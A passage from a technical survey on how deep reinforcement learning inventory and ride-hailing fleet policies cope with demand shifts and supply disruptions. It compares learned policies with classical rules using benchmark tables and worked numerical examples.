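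Alibaba's policy has this responsiveness partly built in. In Xie and colleagues' design, the network outputs five coefficients, which the system multiplies by short-term and long-term past demand, short-term and long-term forecasts, and a constant, then adds the results to get the base-stock target. If the coefficients stay the same and all four demand figures rise by half, the target also rises by nearly half. But after a sudden jump, the long-term average lags behind, and the accuracy of the forecasts depends on the forecasting model. None of the five quantities directly measures the spread of demand, so a change in spread can affect the target only through the coefficients.

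The system also rescales each product's inputs by that product's own history, so one network can handle both a product that sells 10 units a week and one that sells 10,000. But if a product suddenly sells far more than it has in the past, the network still receives an unusual input, unless the training records contain similar jumps.

### The gym-invmgmt benchmark

*gym-invmgmt* (Barati and Hu, 2026) compares about 30 controllers, including learned policies and the rules they might replace, on the same simulated supply chains. The 22 core scenarios use either a five-node chain or a nine-node network in which three factories and two distributors supply one retailer. Demand is stable, follows a trend and a seasonal pattern, combines these with a sudden shock, or replays a volatile month of Walmart sales for one item. Unserved customers either wait or leave. Each controller ran every scenario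 ten times, for 30 periods each time. Its score is its profit as a percentage of the profit earned by an "oracle" given future demand in advance.

In eight scenarios, shortages also affect later demand, so the policy's own failures cause part of the shift. Each period with a shortage multiplies average demand by 0.90, and each period without one multiplies it by 1.01, within fixed limits. Making up for one period with a shortage takes between ten and eleven without one, so demand shrinks over time unless the retailer avoids shortages in at least 91.37% of periods.

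No learned policy was retrained for a particular scenario. However, the reinforcement-learning policies had trained on demand patterns, noise levels and customer behaviour that changed at random between episodes, though not on the exact test cases.

The benchmark also separates "blind" controllers, which have only the demand history, from "informed" ones, which receive the scenario's demand parameters. For stochastic programming, these parameters include average demand in each coming period. Changes in demand are therefore hardly unforeseen for informed controllers.

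| Controller | Information | Stable demand (4 scenarios) | Changing demand (10) | Customers who remember (8) | All 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic programming | Blind | 92 | 61 | 58 | 66 |
| Stochastic programming | Informed | 97 | 99 | 89 | 95 |
| Planning for average demand | Blind | 78 | 36 | 52 | 49 |
| Newsvendor rule | Blind | 83 | 46 | 56 | 56 |
| (s,S) rule | Blind | 86 | 51 | 61 | 61 |
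| Exponential smoothing | Blind | 84 | 45 | 55 | 56 |
| Echelon base-stock rule | Blind | 84 | 50 | 55 | 58 |
| Echelon base-stock rule | Informed | 88 | 67 | 71 | 72 |
| PPO, plain network | Informed | 77 | 56 | 62 | 62 |
| PPO, graph network | Informed | 73 | 57 | 62 | 61 |
| PPO, Transformer | Informed | 74 | 77 | 71 | 75 |
| PPO, Transformer with recent history | Informed | 69 | 59 | 64 | 63 |
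| Base-stock rule with learned correction | Informed | 87 | 68 | 73 | 73 |
| Imitation (DAgger) | Blind | 95 | 33 | 59 | 53 |

Stochastic programming builds a tree of possible demand paths, finds the plan with the best expected profit, places the plan's first orders and repeats the process in the next period. When stock on hand and on order falls to s, an (s,S) rule orders enough to raise it to S. The echelon rule sets a base-stock target for each stage together with everything downstream of it. The blind rules still adjust, because they estimate demand from recent history.

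The largest difference in the table comes from knowing future demand. Under changing demand, stochastic programming scores 61% with a forecast and 99% with the actual demand path, using the same optimiser, so most of its loss comes from the forecast.

The PPO networks were informed and the (s,S) rule was blind, so comparing their losses is not a fair test of whether PPO policies are more robust than rules. When demand goes from stable to changing, the (s,S) rule loses 35 points and the plain PPO network loses 21, while the Transformer gains 3. The informed echelon rule also loses 21 points, and it scores higher than the plain PPO network in both conditions.

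The overall scores show the same pattern. With information, the newsvendor, (s,S) and echelon rules score 70% to 72%, the Transformer 75% and the learned correction 73%. The other PPO policies score about ten points below the rules. Without information, the rules score 56% to 61% and the learned correction 58%. The blind versions of two other PPO policies, the graph network and the Transformer with recent history, stay within about a point of their informed scores of 61% and 63%. So learned policies trained on varied demand were about as fragile as simple rules with the same information.

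Imitation learning gave a very different result. DAgger, which trains a network to copy an expert's decisions, scored 95% under stable demand, more than any other blind controller. Under changing demand it fell to 33%, below every blind rule in the table. A second imitation policy, which copied the oracle and then trained further on stable demand only, fell from 84% to 3%. A network's training conditions seem to matter far more here than whether the controller is a network or a rule.

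Small differences between the learned policies mean little, because Barati and Hu trained many of the networks only once. SAC, another reinforcement-learning algorithm, scored 60% when blind and 40% when informed, a gap that reflects one bad training run more than the value of information. Results also varied widely between scenarios. Under changing demand, the standard deviation of scores was 35 points for the plain PPO network and 32 for the (s,S) rule.

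The clearest advantage of the networks is speed. The Transformer took 0.23 seconds for a 30-period episode, while informed stochastic programming took 7.7 seconds. This difference hardly matters to a shop that orders once a week, but it matters more to a company like Alibaba, whose system covers over a million combinations of product and warehouse.

Classical rules can be fragile too. Tunc, Kilic and colleagues (2011), in *The cost of using stationary inventory policies when demand is non-stationary*, found that a fixed rule can be very expensive when demand varies a lot over time, though it comes close to the optimum when demand information is very uncertain, fixed ordering costs are high and shortages cost little. Stranieri, Kouki and colleagues (2025), in *Classical and Deep Reinforcement Learning Inventory Control Policies for Pharmaceutical Supply Chains*, compared two classical rules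 and a PPO policy with the human-driven ordering of the drug maker Bristol-Myers Squibb. All three, classical and learned, cost less on average than the human-driven policy, but their costs varied more. The human-driven policy had avoided lost sales by holding more stock.

### Hidden regimes and the value of memory

A policy can also use memory to adjust to changes in demand. In *Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Control under Regime-Switching Demand*, Haines and Baisa (2026) simulated a product with average demand of either 5 or 25 units a day. Each day, the average had a 3% chance of switching to the other value, so each regime lasted about 33 days on average. No policy could observe the regime.

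The experiment compared three policies. The first was an (s,S) rule with the best fixed settings a search found for each lead time. The other two were a plain network, or MLP, and an LSTM, a network that carries an internal memory from one day to the next. Both networks received the stock, the deliveries on their way and the last five days of demand. They were trained with PPO on this switching process, so the switches were not a distribution shift for them. The experiment therefore measures how well a policy can follow the kind of changes it was trained on.

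| Lead time (days) | LSTM | MLP | (s,S) rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,738 | 1,724 | 1,625 |
| 3 | 1,185 | 1,004 | 771 |
| 6 | 777 | 431 | 137 |
| 10 | 329 | 151 | −201 |

The figures are total rewards over 5,000 days. With instant delivery the two networks tied, and five days of demand data were enough. With longer lead times the LSTM did better, and at ten days it earned 2.17 times as much as the MLP. The (s,S) rule fell behind fastest as the lead time grew. Its best target at ten days was only 75 units, which limits supply to about 7 units a day when average demand is 15. Any fixed rule would hold too much stock in one regime or too little in the other, and the best one found in the search held too little.

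Haines and Baisa conclude that the advantage of memory keeps growing with lead time, but only the ratio of rewards grows. The difference falls from 346 at six days to 178 at ten. The reward is a compressed version of daily profit, so 2.17 times the reward does not mean 2.17 times the profit. They attribute the weaker statistical result at ten days to noise between episodes, but the noise was about the same as at six days, while the difference had halved.

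Training may explain some of this. Each network was trained only once per lead time, and several were still improving when training stopped, especially the MLP at the ten-day lead time. The daily order limit of 40 units also constrained the (s,S) rule more than the networks.

It is less clear what the LSTM used its memory for. With instant delivery, its internal state differed visibly between high and low demand. With ten-day delivery, the two demand regimes were hardest to tell apart, and the state mostly reflected the cycle of stock building up and running down, even though both networks already received the stock and the deliveries as inputs. The LSTM's higher reward also came with slightly worse service. With six-day delivery, it met 84% of demand, the lowest share of the three, while holding 27 units on average, compared with the MLP's 43.

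### When the past stops predicting demand

The battery-swapping experiment by Leng and colleagues resembles the case of the newsvendor whose demand lost its correlation. They wanted a policy that needs no estimate of the demand distribution. The policy assumes only that demand is a martingale, meaning that the expected value of the next demand equals the latest one, and that demand cannot exceed the station's capacity. It is designed for the distribution that would cost the most among all those that satisfy these conditions, an approach called distributionally robust control.

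If the latest demand was 10 and the station holds 25 batteries, the worst case in the last period is a 60% chance of no customers and a 40% chance of 25, which still averages 10. In earlier periods, the policy calculates the worst case in the same way, using the current cost and the worst-case cost of all later periods.

When demand kept its original pattern, the robust policy had the lowest cost of the six policies that Leng and colleagues tested, at 872.9 per period. IID DP, which assumes that demand in each period is independent of the last, had the highest, at 908.6. The order was the same when demand was more widely dispersed, with the robust policy at 892.5 and IID DP at 933.1. Rolling CE, which uses the latest demand as its forecast, cost 897.5 in that test. Most of the robust policy's lead over the fitted policies therefore came from following recent demand, and preparing for the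 worst case reduced the cost by about another half a percent.

The ranking reversed when demand became independent from one period to the next. IID DP cost 848.9, a fixed base-stock level 858.6 and the robust policy 869.8. The robust policy was designed to handle every possible spread of demand, but only if the link between one period and the next stayed the same.

When Leng and colleagues weakened the link only moderately, instead of removing it completely, the robust policy stayed well ahead, at 873.6 against 896.5. They advise managers to ask whether recent demand is still a reliable signal, and not just whether demand has changed. A shop can check this by calculating the correlation between demand in successive weeks. If the true correlation is zero, estimates from 12 weeks of demand have a standard deviation of about 0.3. Within a quarter, the shop would probably notice if a correlation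 of 0.8 disappeared, but it couldn't distinguish the loss of a 0.3 correlation from noise.

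## Late, partial and missing deliveries from suppliers

Suppliers can deliver late, deliver part of an order or deliver nothing, even while customers buy exactly as before. Operations researchers studied such disruptions long before DRL, and Snyder, Atan and colleagues (2016), in *OR/MS models for supply chain disruptions*, reviewed 180 works on them. One equation covers most of the forms. Liu, Liu and Eisenach, in *Deep RL Dual Sourcing Inventory Management with Supply and Capacity Risk Awareness*, use it at Amazon to model what arrives after an order of q units. If the supplier can send at most U units, then

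arrivals after j weeks = min(U, q) · ρⱼ

where the shares ρⱼ add up to 1. A longer lead time moves the shares to later weeks, and a more variable one makes them differ from order to order. A capacity cut lowers U, and a complete outage sets it to zero. The yield, or fill rate, is the quantity received divided by q. It falls whenever U is below q, but it can also fall for a reason that the equation leaves out, such as a factory that has to discard two-fifths of every batch.

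The table takes a shop that orders 100 units and normally receives them after two weeks.

| Disruption | Order of 100 | Order of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Longer lead time | 100 after four weeks | 200 after four weeks |
| More variable lead time | 100 after one to three weeks | 200 after one to three weeks |
| Yield of 60% | 60 after two weeks | 120 after two weeks |
| Capacity cut to 60 | 60 after two weeks | 60 after two weeks |
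| Complete outage | Nothing | Nothing |

A shop that always orders 100 units and receives 60 can't tell from those deliveries whether the cause is a low yield, where the supplier delivers 60% of any order, or a capacity cut, where it can send at most 60 units. Ordering 167 units would bring in about 100 in the first case but still only 60 in the second. Similarly, a supplier with an average yield of 95% may send 95 units out of every 100, or everything for 19 weeks and nothing in the twentieth. Slightly larger orders make up for the small regular losses but barely help in the week when nothing comes.

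### Why supply disruptions differ from demand shifts

An order of 100 units still puts 100 units on the shelf two weeks later when demand shifts, but it may not after a supply disruption. The disruption changes the transitions of the MDP, and the policy learned the value of each order under the old transitions.

The shop also finds out about a short delivery later than it finds out about a jump in demand. The jump empties the shelf in the same week, but the shortfall comes to light only when the delivery arrives. If the supplier gives no warning, a shop with a two-week lead time places a second order before it discovers that the first one fell short. A drop in the supplier's limit, U, can stay hidden for much longer because, as Liu and colleagues at Amazon point out, a retailer observes the limit only when an order exceeds it. If U drops from 500 to 110, a shop that orders 100 units a week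 notices nothing until it needs 150. Liu and colleagues therefore forecast arrivals directly instead of estimating U.

The shop from the previous section shows how much the right response varies. It sells about 100 units a week, has a two-week lead time and keeps its stock on hand and on order at a target of 344 units. If the lead time doubles to four weeks, the target has to cover five weeks of demand instead of three. With the target still at 344, the shop can sell at most 344/5, or about 69 units a week. Raising the target to 557 corrects this.

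Now suppose that the lead time still averages two weeks but varies with a standard deviation of one week. By the usual approximation, the variance of demand over the period that the target must cover rises from 3 × 20² to 3 × 20² + 100² × 1², so the buffer has to grow from 44 units to about 136. If the supplier instead limits the shop to 60 units a week, the shop sells 60 units a week whatever target it sets, and more useful decisions include finding another supplier or raising the price.

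### How over-ordering spreads a shortage

Ordering more in response to late deliveries can make matters worse. The state of a typical inventory MDP lists only the deliveries due within the lead time, so it omits overdue ones. Suppose that customers want exactly 100 units every week, lead times double to four weeks, and the shop's software treats every overdue delivery as cancelled although the goods are still on their way.

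| Week | Order | Lost sales | Left on the shelf |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 44 |
| 2 | 100 | 0 | 44 |
| 3 | 200 | 56 | 0 |
| 4 | 144 | 100 | 0 |
| 5 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 144 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 8 | 100 | 0 | 144 |
| 9 | 0 | 0 | 144 |
| 10 | 56 | 0 | 188 |

The shop reorders the missing goods, and both orders arrive. The supplier receives orders that swing between 0 and 200 units. If it plans production from those orders, its own suppliers will face swings at least as large. Economists call this growth of order swings along a supply chain the bullwhip effect.

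Competition for scarce goods can also lead shops to inflate their orders. Suppose ten shops each order 100 units from a supplier that has only 600 and divides them in proportion to orders. Each shop receives 60. If one shop doubles its order, it receives about 109 and the others about 55. Once all ten have doubled their orders, each is back at 60, but the supplier has orders for 2,000 units when customers want only 1,000. If the supplier believes those orders and expands to meet them, it will have more stock than customers want. A simulator with a single shop and a fixed U doesn't model these effects.

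Shortages can also spread without any over-ordering. In 1998, strikes at two General Motors parts plants shut down more than 100 other parts plants and 26 assembly plants (Snyder and Shen, 2007, *Managing Disruptions to Supply Chains*).

Alibaba's human buyers over-ordered during China's pandemic lockdowns. *AI vs. Human Buyers* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) compared them with DRL policies whose orders nobody could override. The tests began in April 2020 in Shanghai, at a supermarket chain that Alibaba owns, and continued from August 2020 to November 2021 on its online store Tmall Mart. According to Chicago Booth's *When Retail Buyers Panic, A.I. Keeps Calm*, people placed larger orders than the DRL policies did, yet their products sold out more often. Linwei Xin, one of the researchers, explained that large orders took longer to arrive. In Xin's illustration, doubling an order raises the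 lead time by 30% and cuts the fill rate by 20%. The store then receives 1.6 times the usual quantity, but the product may sell out before the delivery arrives.

The more advanced of Alibaba's two algorithms learned how lead time and fill rate depended on order size. It used fictitious play, a method from game theory in which each side repeatedly adjusts to the other's past behaviour. For goods with sales of $10 million a day, the researchers estimated its benefit at $31 million a year, compared with $19 million for an algorithm that captured less of the supplier's reaction.

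The comparison with people needs some caution, because the algorithms worked best on slow-moving goods such as toilet brushes, while people continued to manage the fast sellers. It is also evidence for tracking a supplier's behaviour, since Liu and colleagues at Alibaba credit the result to the algorithms' ability to recognise changes during lockdowns. It provides little evidence of how a policy that assumed the supplier's behaviour was fixed would have performed.

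Alibaba has since moved to a simpler model of supply. The pandemic system, which Xie and colleagues describe as mainly a response to uncertain yields, needed a separate model for each group of similar products. The network that now orders for all of Tmall is trained with a fixed lead time for each product. Xie and colleagues warn that such a policy may hold too little stock if real lead times are highly random. In their experience, though, the better training that a simple simulator allows matters more than modelling deliveries realistically. That may well hold in ordinary years, which are the only ones in which Alibaba has tested it.

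### Outages with a known frequency and outages never seen

A simulator can include unreliable supply. In their study of drug supply, Stranieri and colleagues simulated random production yields based on company data and expert opinion. Mogre (2025), in *Inventory Control under Supplier Disruption Risk*, analyses a supplier that delivers the complete order with probability p and otherwise delivers nothing, and proves that a base-stock policy is then optimal. In both cases, the policy balances the cost of extra stock against the sales it saves, given the simulated frequency of outages or losses. If the true frequency is higher, that balance is wrong, but the policy has at least been trained to order after a failed delivery.

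If supplier outages never occur in training, the simulator does not reward the policy for holding stock to cover them, so training pushes it to hold none for that purpose. When an outage begins, the network also receives combinations of empty shelves and missing deliveries that were absent from its training, and its orders then depend on how it extrapolates.

Adding disruptions to the simulator makes training harder, so it does not guarantee a good policy. Li, Cheng and Han (2026), in *Delayed Heuristic-Behavior-Target Coupling for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning in Inventory Control*, trained nine existing algorithms five times each on a shop with two suppliers. One supplier delivered after four periods, and the other delivered immediately at a higher price. A good PPO run ended with a cost of about 21 per period, but 12 of the 45 runs ended above 1,010, mostly by a wide margin. When Li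 and colleagues added lasting disruptions to demand and supply, with a risk level the policy could not observe, 24 of 45 runs ended above that threshold. The two counts are only roughly comparable because the second setting averages costs over several risk levels. Li and colleagues' own method, which guides training by planning ahead in a model of the supply chain, avoided these failures in all ten runs started from scratch.

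### What a one-week buffer is worth

Even a policy that knows about outages may be right to ignore them. Suppose that customers buy exactly 100 units a week and that the supplier delivers 100 every week, except that it occasionally misses one delivery and catches up in the next. With steady demand, the only reason to hold extra stock is the missed delivery. A buffer of one week's demand costs h per unit per week. In an outage it saves b per unit. If outages start with frequency λ per week, the buffer pays when

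λ · b > h, so λ > h/b

The exact threshold is h/(b + h), because a unit that the shop sells during the outage costs nothing to hold that week. This is the newsvendor rule with an outage in place of high demand. In *Analysis of a deterministic demand production/inventory system under nonstationary supply uncertainty*, Gullu, Onol and Erkip (1997) derived a similar formula for outage probabilities that change over time.

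With b at 9 and h at 1, the buffer lowers total cost only if outages start more often than about once every nine or ten weeks. If they start once a year, the buffer costs around 5,200 a year and saves 900, so the shop is more than 4,000 a year better off without it, even counting the bad week. Longer outages change this result only a little. A second week of buffer helps only in outages that last at least two weeks, so it lowers cost only if those outages alone start that often.

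Ignoring rare outages can therefore minimise expected cost, so a policy that leaves shelves empty during an outage has not necessarily failed. The raw fall in reward would count the 900 as harm from the shift, but the gap between this policy and the best policy for a world with one outage a year is zero.

The answer reverses when running out is very expensive. If one missing part stops an assembly line, b may be 500 times h, and the buffer is worth its cost even if an outage starts only about once in ten years. But few firms know how often such rare outages start. A firm with five years of records and no outage can rule out, with 95% confidence, only frequencies above about one every 87 weeks, so it can't tell whether outages start once in two years or once in 20. Snyder and Shen say the probability and length of disruptions are very hard to estimate, and call for models that are less sensitive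 to errors in them.

Making a supply chain more robust costs money, though the first improvements can be cheap. In one supply chain that Snyder and Shen examined, a design with 21% fewer stockouts cost only 2% more in normal times. Whether the extra 2% is worth paying depends on how often disruptions occur and how much a stockout costs. A firm that could not survive one long outage may reasonably pay more than it expects to save, which is the reasoning behind risk-averse objectives.

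A policy trained only on variable demand may also keep its stock in the wrong place. Snyder and Shen compare one central warehouse with separate stocks at each shop. When demand varies, the warehouse is better because high sales in one shop offset low sales in another. If the risk is that a stock location shuts down, separate stocks have the same average cost as the warehouse, but that cost varies less because a closure affects one shop instead of all of them.

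### Buying from a second supplier

Stock is a poor defence against long outages. A supplier that is down 5% of the time may miss one week in every 20, or ten weeks in a row out of every 200. The shop needs one week of extra stock to cover the short outages, and uses it every 20 weeks. It needs ten weeks of extra stock to cover the long ones, and uses it once every 200 weeks. A more reliable supplier charges the same surcharge in both cases. *On the Value of Mitigation and Contingency Strategies for Managing Supply Chain* (Tomlin, 2006) shows in general that reliable suppliers become more attractive relative to stock as outages become rarer and longer. It also proves that in a simple case a firm that cares only about expected cost should use just one strategy, which may be to accept the risk and do nothing.

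Liu and colleagues at Amazon applied DRL to a dual-sourcing choice of this kind. A slow source offers a discount, a fast one delivers "just in time", and either may fill only part of an order. They trained on 72 weeks of data for about 80,000 products and backtested on the next 52 weeks. The table gives total discounted reward, with an ordinary base-stock rule at the fast source set to 100.

| Policy | Sources | Reward |
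|---|---|---|
| Base-stock rule | Fast only | 100 |
| DRL | Fast only | 104.78 |
| Tailored base-surge rule | Both | 117.69 |
| DRL | Both | 121.54 |

The tailored base-surge rule places the same order with the slow source every week and uses the fast one to bring stock up to a target. DRL earned about 3% more than this rule. Access to the second source mattered far more than how it was used, adding about 17 points for DRL alone. The training data included partial deliveries, so the policy had learned to allow for them. But the data run from April 2017 to August 2019, and the backtest did not examine any disruption separately. The result therefore shows how well DRL handles ordinary supplier unreliability, but gives no evidence about a crisis like the COVID-19 pandemic, which began a few months later.

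Liu and colleagues did test a limit on Amazon's own storage space. They sampled 100 random paths for the available space and used a second network to forecast a price for it, which the ordering policy treated as an extra holding cost. Average overuse of the space fell from 28.9% to 3.5%, and the reward fell by 0.3%. A planning method based on demand forecasts cut overuse to 13.3% and lowered the reward by 3.1%.

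### Learned policies and simpler rules under disruption

Two studies from 2026 compare learned policies with adaptive rules under explicit shocks. The first, *From Heuristics to Reinforcement Learning* (Badakhshan, Badakhshan and colleagues, 2026), simulates a manufacturer, a wholesaler and a retailer over 52 weeks. The shocks affected demand, not supply, and lead times stayed at one week throughout. Up to three times a year, average demand changed by 10% to 25% for two to four weeks. These shocks reached the wholesaler and the manufacturer through changes in the orders from the next firm down the chain.

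The best simple rule adjusted its stock targets to last week's demand and customer loyalty, using 11 parameters tuned by a genetic algorithm. Without shocks it scored −9.47, slightly better than PPO at −9.61. With shocks PPO scored −19.27 and the rule −25.09, and the retailer's average weekly shortfall was 25 units under PPO against 134 under the rule. Part of PPO's advantage may come from its access to cash balances, unpaid bills and supplier prices, which the rule did not use when setting its targets. Badakhshan and colleagues recommend transparent adaptive rules for stable periods and learned control for volatile ones, and their scores support this recommendation for short swings in demand.

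The second study, *Two-Timescale Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Resilient Operations* (Cho, Stoll and colleagues, 2026), includes supply shocks. It simulates a used-car dealer who orders stock once per period and sets a price for each arriving customer. One PPO policy places the orders and another sets the prices, and both keep learning while the dealer trades. For comparison, the dealer can order by a base-stock rule with regularly updated settings, or charge a fixed markup. Supply shocks reduce and delay deliveries, and demand shocks change the number of customers and the kinds of car they want. The table shows total profit over 2,550 periods, in millions of dollars, averaged across 30 simulations.

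| Shocks | Neither learned | Pricing learned | Ordering learned | Both learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 520.5 | 648.3 | 526.8 | 672.8 |
| Demand only | 517.2 | 667.2 | 522.9 | 677.1 |
| Supply only | 469.5 | 628.2 | 480.1 | 609.2 |
| Both | 467.3 | 608.7 | 480.0 | 664.7 |

Under supply shocks alone, learned ordering added about $11 million to the profit of the simple rules, while learned pricing added $159 million. This is consistent with the capacity equation, because the dealer cannot obtain more cars by ordering more but can charge more for those on the lot. Learning both did slightly worse than learning prices alone, although the confidence intervals overlap. Under joint shocks, learning both did 9.2% better.

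Cho and colleagues also measure each shock's effect over time. "Resistance" is profit in the last five periods of the shock minus profit in the five periods before it. "Recovery" is profit in the last five periods of the recovery window minus profit in its first five. Under joint shocks, the dealer who learned both policies earned $245,000 per period at the end of the shock, $109,000 just after it and $341,000 late in the recovery, which gives a recovery score of $232,000.

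Both measures can be misleading. A dealer whose profit never fell would have a recovery score of zero, and resistance can improve simply because a shock brings in customers. Under demand shocks, even the dealer with a fixed markup and a base-stock rule earned more at the end of the shock than before it.

A second experiment subjected the dealer to 300 periods of restricted supply and swings in demand. Learning both pricing and ordering earned $210,000 per period during the shock, compared with $188,000 for learning only pricing and $160,000 for learning only ordering. Averaged over the two ways of setting prices, learned ordering added the most after supplies returned, at $31,000 per period, compared with $15,000 during the shock. The $8,000 it added before the shock was too small to distinguish from noise.

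If a period is a week, this shock lasts nearly six years, which gives the policies far longer to adjust than most real disruptions would. Learned pricing was compared only with a fixed markup, so a simple rule that raises prices when stock runs low might have produced some of the same gain.

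## Changed travel patterns and fleet disruptions in ride-hailing

Demand and supply can shift for a ride-hailing fleet as they do for a shop, but the fleet's cars also have to be near its riders. An operator with enough cars for every rider can still lose trips because the cars are in the wrong district.

### What changes in a fleet problem

Let Λ be the total number of requests in a period, oᵢ the share that start in region i, and dᵢⱼ the share of region i's riders who want to go to region j. The number of requests from i to j is then

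Λ · oᵢ · dᵢⱼ

and each factor can change by itself. A rainy evening raises Λ. When a large office moves, morning destinations change and so do evening origins. All three factors also depend on the time of day, so a concert that ends an hour late moves the peak without changing the day's totals.

Riders' destinations determine where the cars end up. If 100 riders an hour start in each of two regions and half of each group cross to the other, 50 cars move each way and the fleet stays balanced. If 80 of the first region's riders start to cross, the second region gains 30 cars an hour, which the operator has to drive back empty. A forecast that covers only where trips start would not show this change.

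Longer travel times have the same effect as a smaller fleet. On average, the number of cars carrying riders equals the number of trips per hour times the length of a trip in hours. At 600 trips an hour, ten-minute trips occupy 100 cars and twenty-minute trips occupy 200. A fleet of 150 cars, which had 50 to spare when trips took ten minutes, can serve at most 450 trips an hour when they take twenty. A closed bridge lengthens only some trips, but it can also separate two regions that the policy learned to treat as neighbours. The fleet can also shrink when drivers log off, batteries run down or the operator withdraws its cars.

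### A two-zone example

Suppose an operator has 100 cars and two zones, A and B. In training, 70 of every 100 requests came from A, so the policy places 70 idle cars in A and 30 in B. Then demand reverses, with 30 requests in A and 70 in B. In A, 30 cars find riders and 40 stand idle. In B, 30 riders get a car and 40 do not. The fleet serves 60 of 100 requests, although the numbers of cars and requests are the same as before. With mᵢ cars and nᵢ requests in zone i,

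trips served = Σ min(mᵢ, nᵢ)

A change in total demand hurts this policy less than the reversal does. If requests rise to 120 with the old split, the fleet serves 100, and no other placement would serve more. If requests fall to 80, the fleet serves them all. Retraining would therefore gain nothing in either case, compared with 40 trips per period after the reversal. Total demand matters more for prices and the number of cars on the road, which a rebalancing policy does not decide.

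A policy can recover from the reversal if it observes the current queues and sends idle cars to wherever requests went unserved. Suppose 100 new requests arrive in each period, every trip ends in the zone where it began, and moving a car to the other zone takes one period. The table shows the requests served after the reversal.

| Period | Fixed 70/30 placement | Follows queues | Perfect forecast |
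|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 2 | 60 | 60 | 100 |
| 3 | 60 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | 60 | 100 | 100 |

The policy that follows queues loses 80 requests, 40 before it can observe the change and 40 while the cars drive to B. It also sends 40 cars to B empty. A perfect forecast saves only half of the 80 requests, because cars can't serve anyone while driving to B. Spare cars would help more, since a fleet of 140, with 70 in each zone, could serve either pattern without moving any cars. The policy also needs to count the riders who went without a car, because completed trips alone would show 30 in each zone and hide the higher demand in B.

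A policy that follows queues can even do worse than a fixed placement of cars. If demand reverses every two periods, the cars always arrive just as demand shifts back, and the policy loses 40 requests in every period, while the fixed placement loses 40 in only half of them. But commuters reverse direction at predictable hours, so a policy that takes the time of day as an input can send cars before the queues form.

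### From one day to another

*A Modular and Transferable Reinforcement Learning Framework for the Fleet Rebalancing Problem* (Skordilis, Hou and colleagues, 2021) tested how well a fleet rebalancing policy carries over to other days. The researchers divided a busy part of Chicago into 25 cells about a mile wide. They trained a PPO policy on a random 1% of the ride-hailing trips recorded there on one Friday, about 1,500 requests, with a fleet of 100 cars. Every hour the policy received the number of free cars in each cell, the past hour's requests and the time. It then created fictitious riders, and the existing dispatch software moved free cars by sending them to pick these riders up.

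On the training sample, the policy cut the average wait by 28% compared with no rebalancing. Without retraining, it cut the wait by 38% on the full day, which had 150,493 trips and 10,000 cars. The scale changed a hundredfold, but the distribution hardly shifted because the training sample came from the same trips.

The other days were a harder test. The table compares the policy with a rule that sent cars to match the next hour's actual requests and a rule that reused the forecast from the training day. The percentages are changes in average wait relative to no rebalancing.

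| Day in 2019 | Trips | Wait without rebalancing (minutes) | Learned policy | Perfect forecast | Reused forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fri 13 Sept (training) | 150,493 | 1.38 | −38% | −34% | −17% |
| Sat 14 Sept | 174,350 | 1.13 | −17% | −23% | −3% |
| Tue 17 Sept | 92,601 | 0.94 | −44% | −57% | −46% |
| Fri 20 Sept | 144,849 | 0.87 | −34% | −47% | −24% |
| Fri 1 March | 156,955 | 1.39 | −23% | −31% | −22% |
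| Fri 7 June | 146,131 | 1.25 | −25% | −34% | −19% |
| Fri 6 Dec | 172,392 | 1.50 | −22% | −23% | −13% |
| Mon 2 Sept (Labor Day) | 70,884 | 0.79 | −5% | −22% | −13% |

The policy was trained on a single Friday but shortened waits on all eight days, so some of what it learned generalized. It beat the perfect-forecast rule on that Friday but did worse than the rule on the other seven days, so part of its advantage came from fitting the training day.

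The policy did worst on Labor Day, when it gained less than the reused forecast. Skordilis and colleagues attribute the large gain on Tuesday mainly to the small number of trips, but Labor Day had even fewer, so that can't be the whole explanation. The policy's use of the clock can't be either, because the reused forecast also followed a normal Friday's timetable. This result comes from one policy on one holiday, and the amounts are small, since 5% of 0.79 minutes is about two seconds. The paper's formula also measures waiting only until the software assigns a car, so it excludes the drive to the rider.

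### From one city to another

A policy that expects 25 cells in a fixed order cannot run on a map with 64 regions. Gammelli and colleagues avoided this problem in their New York policy with a graph neural network, which applies the same small calculation to every region, using data from that region and its neighbours. The policy can therefore run on any number of regions, in any order.

They trained a second policy on the morning rush in Chengdu, China, and then tested each policy in the other city without retraining. Regions covered about 1 km² in New York and 6 km² in Chengdu. In a third test, they trained a policy on the inner 16 regions of a larger New York map and used it on all 64. The table compares each transferred policy's reward with that of a policy trained on the test map.

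| Test | Trained on the test map | Transferred | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chengdu policy in New York | 33,886 | 33,397 | −1.4% |
| New York policy in Chengdu | 15,167 | 14,791 | −2.5% |
| 16-region policy on 64 regions | 47,843 | 46,516 | −2.8% |

The network's design mattered more than the city it trained in. In Chengdu, the policy trained in New York earned 11% more than even the best network of another type that had trained in Chengdu. The small loss on 64 regions is less impressive, because the policy trained on that map was already 12.6% behind an optimiser with foresight.

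The main limitation is again that the policies received true average request rates, here those of the new city. In the two-zone example, this would be like giving the policy the new 30/70 demand split. The experiment shows that one rule for placing cars based on a forecast can work in two cities, but it does not test what happens when the forecast is wrong. The Chicago policy had no forecast, only the past hour's requests, and it did much worse on its most unusual day. The two studies use different measures, so the comparison is rough, but it agrees with the gym-invmgmt results, where advance knowledge of demand mattered more than the type of controller.

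### Newer tests and festival days

Later methods try to supply the missing information. *Graph Meta-Reinforcement Learning for Transferable Autonomous Mobility-on-Demand* (2022) adapts the policy to a new city using data from that city, and *MobiWave* (2026) uses signs of drift to guide its training.

Another approach is to predict demand from similar periods in the past. *Regime-Calibrated Fleet Repositioning with a Spatial Queue-Regret Decomposition* (2026) built a library of 373 four-hour blocks of New York trips from January and June 2024. It bases its predictions on the blocks that best match current conditions, and an optimiser, not DRL, then moves the cars. To make the test harder, the researchers removed from training every block with the same month, type of day and hours as the one under test. Riders waited 82.3 seconds on average when a learned model chose the matching blocks and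 85.3 seconds when a hand-tuned formula did.

Replaying past trips gave an average wait of 123.0 seconds. The two shorter waits come from synthetic demand built from the matched blocks, so most of the difference may not be due to better control. When every controller faced the same replayed trips, an older rebalancing method cut the wait to 100.1 seconds.

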